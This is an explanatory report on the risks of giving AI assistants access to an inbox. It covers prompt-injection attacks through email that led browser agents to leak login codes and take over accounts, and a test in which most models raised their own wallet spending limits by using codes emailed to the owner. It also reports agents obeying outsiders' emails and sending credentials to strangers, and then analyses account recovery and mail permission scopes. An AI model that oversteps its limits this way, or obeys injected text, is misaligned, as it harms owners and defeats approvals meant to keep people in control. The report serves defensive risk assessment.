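Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, see and operate the user's browser. In *Claude in Chrome*, Zenity Labs, the research team of a security company, reports an attack that began with an email to the user's Gmail account. When the user asked Claude to summarise their latest emails, Claude read the message and ran the attacker's program in the browser, where the program could use the user's logins.

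The program then watched the inbox for codes and links and sent them to the outsider. With its help, the researchers took over the user's accounts on three services, each of which relied on a different kind of message:

- **Slack** emails a code that is enough to log in. The researchers' server entered the user's address on the sign-in page, and the program passed the code back to it. The form had a CAPTCHA, which didn't stop the request.
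- **X** emails a code for resetting the password. The researchers requested one, received it from the program and completed the reset.
- **Claude.ai**, Anthropic's own chat service, emails a sign-in link. The researchers requested one and used it to open a session.

Only the X takeover changed a password, so an owner would have had less chance of noticing the other two.

In the takeovers, Claude only had to read one email and start one program, which did the rest. Even a model trained never to pass on login codes would have had no chance to refuse, because the codes did not have to go through the model. The attack resembles the theft of an access token in this respect, except that a misleading email was enough to start it.

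The researchers also used the browser to copy the inbox and to share the user's Google Drive files with an outside account. Zenity Labs found that the first stage of the attack worked even in the extension's "ask before acting" mode, in which the user approves Claude's plan. People often approve a plan that matches their request, and a request to read and summarise mail suits this attack well.

The Claude.ai account may have been the most valuable of the three. It contained the user's past conversations and uploaded files, along with any connectors the user had set up, such as those for Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar. An intruder who used the inbox to get into a connected AI account could therefore keep reading the mail after losing direct access to the inbox.

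Zenity Labs first reported the problem to Anthropic on 27 December 2025. Anthropic closed the report a month later as "informative". Zenity Labs had sent a second report in January describing the account takeovers, but HackerOne, the company that handles such reports for Anthropic, closed it as a duplicate. Anthropic then told Zenity Labs that the report was not eligible for its disclosure programme. According to Zenity Labs, the weaknesses still existed when it published its findings in 2026. The test shows that the attack could work, but Zenity Labs does not say how many times it tried, so the success rate is unknown.

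### Agents that raised their own spending limits

Neither browser assistant would have requested a code if an outsider hadn't planted instructions. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), from Cornell Tech and Yale, tested what agents do when nobody interferes. They used a service from the financial technology company Circle that lets an owner put an AI agent in charge of a wallet holding USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit.

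The owner can cap how much the agent spends per payment, day, week or month. Changing a cap requires a one-time code, which Circle emails to the owner. The code is meant to show that a person has approved the change.

Breckenridge and colleagues gave an agent access to the owner's email, a web browser and the wallet. They set a limit of 0.01 USDC, about one cent, per payment and per day. The agent's standing instructions were to act only on the user's requests, to treat the contents of emails as data, and to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints. Its task was to pay the three invoices in the inbox, each for 0.01 USDC, so paying one would reach the daily limit. The task did not mention the limit, the emailed code or how to change either.

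The researchers ran this test 20 times with each of ten models. Nine raised their own limit in at least one run by asking Circle for the change, finding the code in the inbox and entering it. The tenth, Claude Opus 5.5, never raised its limit, but paid what the limit allowed and told the user which invoices remained.

In one run that the researchers reproduce, Circle refused the first payment, and Claude Sonnet 5 then raised the daily limit to 5 USDC, although it needed only 0.03, and the monthly limit from 1 to 50. It paid the invoices, told the user what it had changed, and offered to reverse the changes. An owner who read that message would learn about the new limits, but too late if they relied on the cap to protect a larger balance and something else had already gone wrong.

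Nine out of ten is the share of models that raised the limit at least once, whether they did so in one run of 20 or in all of them. Rates varied widely between models, and more capable models were not clearly better or worse. Even a model with only a 5 per cent chance of raising its limit each time it meets one would, if it met one weekly, have about a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of doing so at least once in a year. Claude Opus 5.5 never raised the limit in 20 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

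Breckenridge and colleagues warn that an owner could test an agent, see it respect the limit, and later switch to a model that doesn't. The owner would get no sign that the safeguard had stopped working, because the wallet, the limit and the emailed code would be unchanged.

The press coverage blurred the difference between agents acting alone and agents under attack. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) opens with the finding that nine out of ten models bypassed their spending caps. In the test that produced that figure, nobody tricked the agents. They were paying genuine invoices at the user's request, and the money went to the intended recipients. The code also never left the system, so this case falls outside Willison's lethal trifecta.

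### How far the result extends to other accounts

The agents' behaviour can be read more charitably, although they had standing instructions to ask when a request conflicted with the user's constraints, and a spending cap is a clear example of one. They were told in the task that they were working without human supervision, which may have discouraged them from stopping to ask. The sums were tiny, as Claude Sonnet 5 noted when it reported the change. The owner had also given the agent both the wallet and the inbox, which a model might take as permission to use them together.

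The test also made the step easy, because the wallet tool had one command for raising the limit and another for entering the code. An agent that uses "Forgot password?" to get into an online shop would have to think of doing so, find the form and choose a new password for an account that its owner had not connected to it. None of these tests included that situation. In the wallet test, agents gained more power over an account they could already use.

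Still, the steps are similar. The agent met an obstacle during a task, triggered a message to its owner, and used the code in that message as if it were the owner. A login page can block an agent just as a spending cap can. Breckenridge and colleagues also cite a case that Anthropic reported, in which early versions of its Claude Mythos Preview model looked for credentials in data about running programs and accessed resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. That case did not involve an inbox, but it suggests that some models will look for credentials that nobody has given them.

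The tests therefore provide fairly strong evidence that agents will use an emailed code to remove a limit on a tool they already have, but only indirect evidence that they will reset the passwords of unrelated accounts.

### The same wallet with an outsider

In a second version of the invoice test, an outsider emailed the owner's inbox to rush the agent and assure it that it could raise the limit. Seven of the ten models raised the limit, fewer than without the email. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised it less often than before. In these runs they identified the email as a likely prompt injection and left the decision to the user.

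The attack worked as a warning to these two models, which raised the limit less often than in the original test. A model can therefore be good at recognising hostile text without reliably respecting its owner's limits. If a filter had removed the outsider's email before the agent saw it, both models would have raised the limit as often as they did in the original test.

The third version was closer to what most people ask of an email assistant. The user asked only for a short summary of new messages, and the outsider wanted a payment of 0.02 USDC, twice the limit. The outsider, who could not see the agent's replies, sent a series of emails impersonating the owner. The later ones answered questions the agent was likely to ask. Five of the ten models raised the limit and paid.

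In one published run, DeepSeek V3.1 twice asked the user whether to go ahead, then treated another email from the outsider as the user's answer. Asking for approval protects the user only if the agent ignores answers from channels that outsiders can write to, and anyone can send email to an inbox. In that run, the test software also alerted the agent whenever a new email arrived, as a product that monitors the inbox might. An assistant that checks mail only when its user asks may be harder to mislead step by step, though it could still read all the emails at once.

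The outcome depended heavily on the model. Models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families often paid the outsider, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in one run of 20. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. The researchers revised the emails until they found a version that worked on as many models as possible, then used that version on all of them. Emails written for a single model might succeed more often, so the results are better read as a minimum.

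Sending such emails costs almost nothing, so an outsider can write to thousands of people without knowing which of them use a vulnerable model. The tests can't show how many owners have connected both a wallet and an inbox to the same agent. That number limits what an outsider could gain from this attack, but the same method could be used against any account that accepts an emailed code.

### Circle's warning

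Breckenridge and colleagues reported their results to Circle on 22 September 2026. Circle acknowledged the report and added a warning to its documentation that customers should never give an AI agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives Circle's codes. Circle explains that anyone who can read that inbox can log in to the wallet and carry out any operation, including changing the spending limits, and it advises owners to enter the codes themselves.

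The tests began with an agent that was already using the wallet, but the warning also applies to an agent or intruder with access only to the inbox. Circle's login needs only an email address and an emailed code, so either could log in and start a session that lasts 28 days. Circle says that changing a limit triggers a second code, but that code also arrives by email, so it gives no extra protection against someone who can read the inbox.

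Another version of Circle's login page presents this as a feature rather than a danger. By default only the owner receives the code, and an agent with access to the inbox can log in on the owner's behalf. This is convenient for an owner who wants an agent to run the wallet unattended, but the same access gives the agent control of the limits meant to contain it.

Breckenridge and colleagues call the warning sensible but note that it relies on the owner to act. Circle still uses the same procedure for changing a limit, so an agent that reaches the inbox by some other route, such as a stored password or a browser logged in to webmail, can still use the codes. They add that other companies' agent wallets use similar designs.

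### An ordinary request from a colleague

*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, tested requests that could have come from a colleague, whereas the outsiders in the other tests mostly relied on text that an agent should have treated as suspicious. The researchers built an email agent on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents, and gave it a Gmail inbox filled with invented business messages. They ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and with two sets of instructions, one general and one that required it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

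In one scenario, someone claiming to be the team lead wrote from an outside Gmail address and asked for login details during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and server credentials. In another, the agent answered a casual request for the week's customer export by sending a file on 247 companies. The agent failed both tests under both sets of instructions, even though the stricter set covered exactly this kind of request.

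It did better against technical tricks. When a malicious app asked for access to a Google account, it checked where the app would send the user and refused to approve it. With the general instructions, it opened a fake gift card page and entered made-up details before recognising the fraud, while with the stricter instructions it refused at once.

The test didn't involve one-time codes, but an agent that sends database passwords to a stranger would probably send a login code too. Stored passwords are the easier target because they work until someone changes them, so the outsider doesn't need to trigger a message or act within ten minutes.

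The agents' different jobs may explain much of the gap between GPT-5.4's failure and the GPT models' resistance in the wallet test. Breckenridge and colleagues told their agent that an email is never an instruction. Varonis built an agent to handle requests that arrive by email, so it can't ignore them all. It has to work out who is asking, which is difficult when the only evidence is the message itself. An owner can tell an agent that only summarises mail to ignore every request in it, but can't do the same with one that answers mail, so a model's good results at summarising may not carry over.

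*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports similar behaviour in a less controlled setting. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts and lasting memory and could run commands on a computer. The eleven cases described include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners and agents that disclosed sensitive information. The study was exploratory and designed to find failures, not to measure how common they are.

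### Whether read-only access would have been enough

None of the tests compared a read-only mail connector with one that had more permissions, but the tools each agent used show whether it needed to do more in the mailbox than read. The table describes what happened when the attack or the agent's own attempt succeeded.

| Test | What the agent could read | Who requested the code | How the code or secret got out | What it gave | Would read-only mail access have been enough? |
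|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, by Chaikin and Sahib | Gmail, through the user's logged-in browser | The agent, misled by a Reddit comment | A public reply on Reddit | Login to the user's Perplexity account | Yes, together with the browser |
| Claude in Chrome, by Zenity Labs | Gmail, through the user's logged-in browser | The outsider's software | A program in the browser sent it to the outsider | The user's Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts | Yes, together with the browser |
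| Invoices with no outsider, by Breckenridge and colleagues | The owner's inbox | The agent, on its own initiative | It stayed with the agent, which entered it in the wallet | A higher spending limit | Yes, together with the wallet |
| Email summary with an outsider, by Breckenridge and colleagues | The owner's inbox | The agent, misled by emails | It stayed with the agent, which entered it in the wallet | A higher spending limit and a payment to the outsider | Yes, together with the wallet |
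| OpenClaw agent, by Varonis | A company inbox | Nobody, because the passwords were already in the mail | An email to the outsider | Cloud, database and server credentials | No, because the agent had to send an email |

In four of the five rows, limiting the agent to read-only mail access would have changed nothing, because the agent used another tool to do what that limit would have blocked. In two of them, it sent the codes out through the browser. In the wallet tests, the agent that read the code also used it, so the code didn't need to be sent anywhere else. In Varonis' test, removing the agent's ability to send email would have stopped the theft, unless the agent had another way to send the data out.

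An assistant's tools can also change after its owner has given it access to mail. If the owner adds a wallet months later, the conditions are the same as in the invoice test.

In the two browser tests, Comet and Claude in Chrome read Gmail through the user's logged-in session, without the user having connected Gmail to an AI product. Google therefore had no reason to show a consent page, and no scope limited what the assistant could do there. This access would not appear in the list of apps connected to the owner's Google account, because to Google it looks like the owner reading the mail.

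## Listing the accounts that an inbox can open

Before granting access to an inbox, its owner can find which accounts it opens by listing their accounts and repeatedly applying one rule to the list.

The rule comes from research on account access graphs, which Sven Hammann and other computer scientists introduced in *User account access graphs* (2019). Each graph shows a person's accounts, devices, passwords and documents, with arrows showing which give access to which others. Reviewing accounts one at a time misses weaknesses in the links between them, such as a half-forgotten mailbox that can reset an important account's password. The full method covers even letters that come by post, but judging an inbox grant only requires following the arrows that start from the inbox.

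### The procedure

1. List the accounts, including every mailbox and any account used to sign in to others.
2. For each account, write down every login and recovery method as the set of proofs it requires, such as {emailed link} or {texted code, app code}.
3. Write down what a reader of the inbox starts with. This is every message that arrives there, plus facts an intruder can know, such as the owner's name and email address.
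4. Mark an account as exposed if the reader has every proof in at least one of its sets.
5. Add whatever the newly exposed accounts provide. A second mailbox provides the messages sent to it, and a Google or Facebook account may provide logins to other websites.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until nothing new appears.

An intruder can enter an account with any one set of proofs it accepts, but needs every proof in that set. An extra proof can therefore protect the account only if it is added to an existing set. An owner who registers a phone number as a backup for email creates a new set, which makes the account easier to enter for anyone who can read the texts.

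Let R be the set of proofs the reader has, and let an account have methods m₁, m₂ and so on, each a set of proofs. The account is exposed if mᵢ ⊆ R for at least one i, meaning that R contains every proof in mᵢ. R only grows, so the order in which the owner checks the accounts doesn't affect the result. Another round is needed only if the last one exposed a new account, so ten accounts take at most ten rounds.

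An inbox reader doesn't have the owner's passwords, but if a message can reset a password, the owner should replace "password" in the set with that message. Wang and colleagues give the example of a website that requires a password and a texted code to log in, but also lets users reset the password with a texted code. The set {password, texted code} then becomes {texted code}.

Read access to a mailbox also doesn't include a login to the account behind it. A read-only connector can show a reset link sent to a Gmail address, but it can't use the "Sign in with Google" button on another website, because that requires a login to the Google account. An assistant that works in the owner's browser, such as Comet or Claude in Chrome, may have that login too, in which case the owner should include it in step 3.

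It is safer to assume that anyone who can read an inbox knows the owner's personal details, because old mail is full of them and some services accept them as proof of identity. When Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) tried to regain access to accounts on websites for *We've Disabled MFA for You*, some sites asked for the date they had created the account or the name of their internet provider. The welcome email would show the creation date.

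### Finding the accounts

Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, drew account access graphs for 20 people in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. An inbox owner could list their accounts by answering the same questions in the same order. The interviewer asked about devices and how to unlock them, then about email accounts, and then, for each account, what the login required and how the person would reset a forgotten password. The interviewer next asked about accounts used to sign in to other services, then prompted for missing accounts by category, such as shops, social media and banks, and finally asked about anything important or unusual that hadn't come up. People who didn't know how they would recover an account could look in its settings.

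The interviewer did not try to record every account because that would have taken too long. Hammann and colleagues merged accounts that worked the same way into a single box in the graphs. An inbox owner with accounts at 40 online shops can likewise write one line for all the shops that send a reset link to the same mailbox.

Welcome messages, receipts and old reset emails in a mailbox show where its owner has accounts. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis at ETH Zurich, proposes building the graph automatically from a person's email archive and the data exports that privacy laws require. An assistant or intruder could search the same mail and find accounts the owner has forgotten.

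Clicking "Forgot password?" is a more reliable way to see which recovery methods a service offers than reading its help pages. Amft and colleagues set up and recovered accounts on 71 websites, and the methods available matched those on the help pages for only nine. The check should stop before a new password is set. On a service that follows OWASP's advice, requesting a reset does not by itself change the account.

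The interviews suggest that most people will find something they didn't expect. Seven of the 20 participants had at least one cycle, a chain of accounts or devices that led back to its start. In three cases the cycle was two mailboxes that could each recover the other. One participant said that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone". The participants were 19 to 40 years old, and the researchers recruited them partly through posters on two university campuses, so other people's accounts may be arranged differently.

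### Ten accounts, three kinds of access

Suppose the woman with the online shop account has nine other accounts and is considering an assistant that would read her main mailbox, her texts or both. The table shows what is enough to enter each account and the round in which the procedure marks it as exposed. Where a message can reset a password, the table lists access to that message instead of the password.

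| Account | What is enough to get in | Email readable | Texts readable | Both readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Link to main mailbox | Round 1 | No | Round 1 |
| Old mailbox | Code to main mailbox | Round 1 | No | Round 1 |
| Social network | Code to main mailbox, or texted code | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Messaging app | Texted code | No | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Health insurer | Link to main mailbox and texted code | No | No | Round 1 |
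| Airline | Link to old mailbox | Round 2 | No | Round 2 |
| Music service | Login to social network | Round 2 | Round 2 | Round 2 |
| Main mailbox account | Code to old mailbox and texted code | No | No | Round 2 |
| Photo storage | Login to main mailbox account | No | No | Round 3 |
| Bank | Texted code and code from a card reader | No | No | No |
| **Exposed accounts** | | **5** | **3** | **9** |

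Read access to email alone directly opens the shop account, the social network account and the old mailbox. The old mailbox then opens the airline account she set up years ago, and the social network account opens the music service. Neither the airline nor the music service has ever sent a message to the inbox that the assistant reads, so searching it for reset emails would not reveal these two accounts.

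Text access alone opens three accounts. Email and text access open a total of six different accounts when judged separately, but nine when combined. The insurer's account and the main mailbox account both need the combination. The insurer requires a proof from each inbox. The main mailbox account requires a texted code and a code sent to the old mailbox, which the reader can open only through the main mailbox. If she connects her email in March and her texts in June, checking only the June request would therefore miss most of what it adds.

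Once an intruder who could only read the mail opens the main mailbox account, they can also send and delete mail, use the account to sign in to the photo storage, and perhaps register their own recovery address. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the graphs to cover such changes, in which a user or an intruder adds or removes credentials over time.

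The list also shows that the most helpful single change would be to make the old mailbox recoverable only with a code from an app. Someone who could read her email would then be unable to open the old mailbox or the airline account, leaving three exposed accounts. Someone who could read both her email and her texts would also lose access to the main mailbox and the photo storage, so the total would fall from nine to five. The drawback is that she could lock herself out by losing the app. Büttner and Gruschka, who studied people's account settings, point out that an arrangement must keep intruders out without locking out the owner.

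### How often email alone is enough

In the example, email alone opens half the accounts. Real websites are often less careful. In 2017, Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key*, examined the 500 websites with the most traffic. They could create an account on 245 of them, and 239 of those had a recovery procedure. They wrote each recovery method as a set of required proofs, much as in the procedure above, and then counted the websites that an intruder with the victim's mailbox could enter:

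- 232 websites (97.1 per cent) used email in at least one recovery method.
- 213 (89.1 per cent) had a method that required nothing but email.
- 201 (84.1 per cent) remained when the intruder also had to be able to obtain the username.
- 194 (81.1 per cent) remained after removing those that challenged or blocked an unusual login.

The paper's introduction puts reliance on email at 92.5 per cent, which matches none of these counts, so the counts are safer to quote.

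Li and colleagues tested whether 239 websites checked for unusual logins. They logged in from the same computer every day for a week, then tried again three weeks later while posing as a user in another country, with a different browser and operating system. Only 14 of the websites blocked the login or required more proof. Eight of those 14 were among the 30 busiest websites, so this protection may cover a larger share of a person's accounts than it does of websites.

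For an assistant, 213 may be more accurate than 194. Li and colleagues assumed that the intruder knew a username only if it was the email address or the site emailed it during recovery, but an assistant that can search years of mail could often find it in a welcome message. An assistant running on the owner's laptop would also pass a check for unfamiliar devices.

The true exposure could be lower than the study found. The researchers assumed that nobody used optional second factors, because all 35 websites that offered them left them off by default and a 2015 estimate put their use among Google users at no more than 6.4 per cent. That estimate is too old to rely on now, and the 81.1 per cent figure doesn't apply to an owner who has turned second factors on.

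The researchers also had to leave out websites that required a local phone number or an existing membership, including most online banks. An intruder with access only to the email could not get into accounts on any of the six financial websites that remained, which usually required two or three proofs together. This is reassuring, but six is a small sample, so owners may still want to check their own bank.

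Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, rechecked the 239 websites in April 2019. The recovery procedures of 198 had not changed. Of the rest, 19 had added recovery methods, six had removed some, four were no longer accessible and one had dropped logins. More websites than before accepted email alone. About one in six had changed something in two years, so an owner's list can go out of date even if the owner changes nothing.

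### Why texts can open the mailbox

Email providers can't send a reset link to a mailbox that the customer is locked out of. Li and colleagues found that the 11 providers in their sample relied on phones for account recovery much more than other kinds of website did, and suggest that providers would rather not send customers to a competitor's mailbox. None of the 11 had a recovery method that required more than one proof of identity.

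In the example, the woman's main mailbox required a code sent to the old mailbox as well as a texted code. If it had accepted the texted code alone, someone who could read only her texts could have opened the main mailbox in the first round, and through it every account except the bank, exposing nine accounts instead of three. The main mailbox's recovery settings are therefore the first to check when an assistant asks to read texts.

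The harm depends on which accounts are exposed, not only on how many. Li and colleagues looked at what an intruder could do in 17 popular accounts. Amazon required the full payment details again before sending goods to a new address, but eBay let a user change the address without them. An intruder in a Dropbox account could see all the stored files, while the main loss on the news and weather websites was personal details. One exposed account with a saved card may matter more than ten newspaper logins, so the list should also record what each account contains and what an intruder could buy with it.

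### Newer figures for email and texts

More recently, Wang and colleagues tested 50 major websites between August and October 2024. With two-factor login turned off, 49 of them let users log in with a single proof. Access to the owner's email was enough to get into accounts on 44 of these (89.8 per cent), much more often through a password reset than through an emailed login code or link. Codes sent to the owner's phone were enough on 31 (63.3 per cent). Adding up the access patterns that Wang and colleagues list gives 48 of 49 for someone who could receive both. The remaining website required a security question as well as email.

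The result for email is almost the same as the 89.1 per cent that Li and colleagues found in 2017 before removing any websites for usernames or login checks. The result for phones is very different from 2017, when only 16.7 per cent of websites accepted a phone alone. Part of the gap must come from the samples, because Wang and colleagues chose leading companies in six industries, whereas the earlier list covered busy websites from around the world. But the 2019 check had already found that more websites were adding phone recovery, so an owner should probably treat a request to read texts as seriously as a request to read email. Both studies also count codes that arrive by voice call, which an assistant with access only to texts would not see.

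Turning on two-factor login helps less than it might. Of the 50 websites, 33 offered it, and 18 of those still let a user reset the password by email alone. After the reset, the website asks for the second factor, but many websites can send that as a message too.

The published patterns set a minimum for someone who can read both email and texts:

- On 28 of the 33 websites, messages alone are enough to reset the password.
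- On 28 of the 33, a password and a code sent by message are enough to log in.
- At least 28 + 28 − 33 = 23 websites must therefore appear in both groups.

On at least 23 of the 33 websites, the rules allow someone who can read the owner's email and SMS messages to get into an account with two-factor login, if the owner receives the codes by message. Getting codes only from an app would block this route on websites that don't offer messages as an alternative.

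Wang and colleagues did not test for risk checks, which may stop some of these attempts. *There's More Than Just Login Protection*, a summary of research on risk-based account recovery, explains that some services assess the recovery request and, if it looks suspicious, require another proof or block it. The researchers found such checks at Amazon, Google and LinkedIn.

### Getting a second factor removed

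When an owner uses an app for the codes, whether every set of proofs includes the app depends on what the service does when a customer claims to have lost it. Amft and colleagues tested this in 2022 by creating accounts on 71 websites, turning on a second factor, and claiming a week later to have lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They still had the password and the mailbox, and they did not use any backup codes they had saved.

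The researchers got back into 37 accounts (52 per cent), lost access to 30, and received no answer about the other four. Access to the mailbox was enough for 26 of the 37. Some of these websites had used email as the second factor from the start, while others asked the researchers to confirm by email that they wanted to turn off the second factor. Two websites treated the account as a team's and asked its owner to approve the request. That message went to the same mailbox, so the researchers approved the request themselves.

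The email address alone was enough to recover 26 of the 71 accounts in this study, or about 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues cite the study as showing 52.1 per cent, but that is the total for every kind of proof.

Even that is probably too high for read-only access, because many of the recoveries involved writing to a support team from the owner's address, which a reader can't do. But six websites used email as the main second factor, so a reader would only have needed to see the code. Three others turned off the second factor after 3 to 14 days and sent warnings to the mailbox during the wait.

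Thirteen of the other websites demanded identity documents or other papers such as bank receipts, which the researchers declined to provide, and ten refused to help without the second factor or the chosen backup. Nine websites let the researchers back in after explicitly warning that they would not, so an owner can't rely on the warning shown when turning on the second factor.

The sample included 28 top-ranked websites, 27 random ones and 16 that the researchers chose because they were unusual or sold security products, so the percentages don't describe websites in general. The researchers also used free accounts with little in them, and one company let them in for that reason. A support team might take more care with an account that has years of purchases. But Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues ran a similar test on 78 popular services in *Adventures in Recovery Land*, and Amft and colleagues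 report that this test also recovered about half of the accounts.

### Exceptions during recovery

Attackers can exploit other gaps without involving a support team. In *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Rao and Sonkeri (2025) reported on the recovery procedures of 22 popular websites that offered a second factor. Every website had at least one of 15 weaknesses. Some of these are minor, such as failing to send an alert after a change in settings, and the slides don't list how many websites had each. The finding therefore doesn't mean that someone who can read an inbox could get into all 22.

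Several of the weaknesses would change an owner's list, though. Some websites didn't ask for the second factor during recovery. Others skipped it on a device the owner had used before, so an assistant on the owner's laptop could open an account that an outsider couldn't. The owner can check by requesting a reset from that laptop and seeing whether the website requires the app code. If it doesn't, the app isn't part of what that assistant needs to open the account.

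Rao and Sonkeri also found websites that let people keep the old password after recovery, which gives the owner fewer signs of a takeover. They found recovery links or codes that lasted a week, so an attacker who checked the mailbox only once a day could still find them before they expired.

Some websites also accepted a recovery address without checking that it belonged to the account owner, so messages sent to a mistyped address could reach a stranger's inbox. While making the list, the owner should read each recovery address letter by letter and remove any that are wrong or no longer in use, because anyone who gets into an abandoned mailbox can still use it to open the account.

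## What a mail permission lets an assistant see

The list of exposed accounts assumes that whoever reads the inbox can see every message in full. Some mail permissions show less, and others allow much more than reading. The mail provider enforces these limits, so they still hold if a prompt injection misleads the model or a thief steals the access token.

### Reading and more in Gmail

Google sorts Gmail scopes into three tiers: non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted. Restricted scopes give wide access to the mailbox, and Google applies its strictest review to apps that request them.

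An assistant that only reads mail would normally ask for gmail.readonly, which Google describes as "View your email messages and settings". It lets an app fetch any message in full, so the app can see a reset link, or a code in the body or subject line.

The gmail.modify scope gives access to the same messages and also lets an app write and send mail and move messages to the trash. The only thing it doesn't allow is permanently deleting messages without moving them to the trash first. Both scopes expose the same accounts to takeover, but gmail.modify lets a misled assistant forward a reset message and then hide it in the trash, much as in Willison's example.

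Google's broadest Gmail scope adds the ability to delete mail permanently, and Google tells developers to request it only if their app needs to do that. Google's *Restricted Scopes* shows that the same scope also covers any use of IMAP, POP3 and SMTP, the older standards that mail programs use to fetch and send mail. An assistant that connects to Gmail through IMAP therefore has the widest Gmail permission Google offers, even if it only reads mail. If its maker calls it read-only, only the maker's software enforces that limit.

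### Headers without the message

The gmail.metadata scope looks safer because it gives an app each message's labels and headers but not the body, and Google doesn't allow an app to request the full message with it. Reset links and sign-in links are in the body, so the app can't read them.

An app with only metadata access can still read an email's subject line, because the subject is a header. Google's *Gmail API . users . messages*, a reference page for programmers, lists it alongside the To and From lines. Some services put the one-time code in the subject so that customers can read it in a phone notification, and the app can read it there too.

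Take the woman with ten accounts, five of which were exposed to anyone who could read her main mailbox. With metadata access alone, the online shop is safe because it sends a link. Her old mailbox and the social network send codes, so the result depends on where they put them:

- If both put the code in the body, no account is exposed.
- If only the old mailbox's provider puts it in the subject, two are exposed: the old mailbox and the airline account it opens.
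- If only the social network does, two are exposed: the social network and the music service.
- If both do, four are exposed.

A user can find out whether a service puts its codes in the subject line or the body by opening an old code email from that service. The inbox list is a poor guide because it usually runs the subject and the first words of the message together. Gmail's record of a message also includes a "snippet", a short part of the text that could contain a code, but Google doesn't list the snippet among the things an app receives in the metadata format.

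Metadata also shows who writes to the owner, and so which services the owner uses. Google puts gmail.metadata in its restricted tier, which is stricter than the tier for the scope that only lets an app send mail in the owner's name.

### Only the message on the screen

Google has narrower scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. According to Google's *Scopes*, one gives temporary access to the subject and other metadata of the open message. Another gives access to the content of the open message and the rest of its thread. A third gives access to the content only after the user does something in the add-on, such as choosing a menu item.

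Scopes that limit an add-on to the email the owner has open make it much harder to exploit a password reset the owner didn't request. An outsider can still make a service send the reset link, but the add-on can't see it until the owner opens the email, and the owner may then wonder why it came. The protection is weaker for codes the owner has requested, because an add-on running when the owner opens the message could read a code that still works. These scopes also prevent an add-on from summarising the week's mail, so they suit an assistant that helps with one message at a time.

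The permission to read only the open thread is hard to recognise on the consent page. It reads "View your email messages when the add-on is running", which sounds much like the wording for the whole mailbox. The word "add-on" doesn't guarantee a narrow permission, because add-ons can also request gmail.readonly. Apps Script, Google's tool for writing add-ons, may give a new script full mailbox access by default. Developers must replace that scope before publishing, but a script written for personal use may still have it.

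### Microsoft's mail permissions

Apps reach Outlook mail through an interface called Microsoft Graph. According to Microsoft's list of permissions, Mail.Read lets an app read the signed-in user's whole mailbox. Mail.ReadBasic leaves out the body, preview and attachments but includes the subject line, so, like gmail.metadata, it exposes any codes that appear there.

Microsoft's *New basic read access to a users mailbox* (2019) introduced the basic read permission with the example of an app that copies the sender, time and subject of each new email into a company's customer records. If the app did this for every message, any verification code in a subject line would also be copied into those records, where colleagues could read it.

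An employee can usually grant Mail.Read without an administrator's approval. Mail.Read.Shared also covers mailboxes that colleagues share with the employee. If the company's support mailbox is one of them, the assistant may see login emails for the company's own accounts, which is the weakness De Ceukelaire exploited.

An app can also work without a signed-in user. This requires an administrator's approval and by default gives the app access to every mailbox in the organisation. The administrator can limit the app to named mailboxes, excluding those that receive recovery messages for important accounts.

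| Permission | Reset link | Code in the body | Code in the subject | Messages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Visible | Visible | Visible | All |
| gmail.modify | Visible | Visible | Visible | All |
| Full Gmail access, including IMAP | Visible | Visible | Visible | All |
| gmail.metadata | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | All |
| Add-on, metadata | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | The open message |
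| Add-on, content | Visible | Visible | Visible | The open message, sometimes its thread |
| Mail.Read (Microsoft) | Visible | Visible | Visible | All |
| Mail.ReadBasic (Microsoft) | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | All |

### No limit by sender, label or age

Neither the Gmail scopes that cover the whole mailbox nor Microsoft's mail permissions let the owner share only mail from certain senders, with a certain label, or older than a certain date.

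Google's *Searching for Messages* explains how an app can request only the messages that match a sender, date or label. An assistant that tracks parcels could request only mail from delivery companies. But the app chooses the filter for each request, and its token also works without one. A thief with the token can ignore the filter, and so can an assistant that writes its own searches.

Limiting access by message age would do the most to protect accounts. If a permission covered only messages at least a day old, nearly all reset links and codes would have expired by the time the assistant saw them, while receipts and travel plans would still be useful. The available scopes don't include this limit, so an owner who wants it has to arrange it another way, for example by having the assistant read a separate mailbox.

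### What Google checks

Google reviews apps before they can ask the general public for restricted scopes. Under Google's *Verification requirements*, the developer must:

- prove ownership of the app's website and publish a privacy policy;
- show that the app has an acceptable purpose, such as making users more productive;
- record a video of the consent page and of each feature that uses the data;
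- ask for the narrowest scopes that work, and explain why narrower ones would not.

The rules also bar the company from selling the mail data or using it for advertising or credit decisions. Its staff may read messages only if the user agrees to let them see specific ones, or in a few other cases such as investigating abuse.

If the app can reach the mail from or through a server, an outside assessor approved by Google must examine it every year. Google's *Security Assessment* explains that the assessor checks whether the app handles data securely and deletes it when a user asks. The check uses a security standard from OWASP, and its strictness depends partly on how many users the app has and which scopes it requests.

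The assessment is most relevant to stolen tokens and stored copies of mail. A company that has passed it is less likely to leave its tokens unprotected, and the rule limiting staff access reduces the number of people who might see a code in a log.

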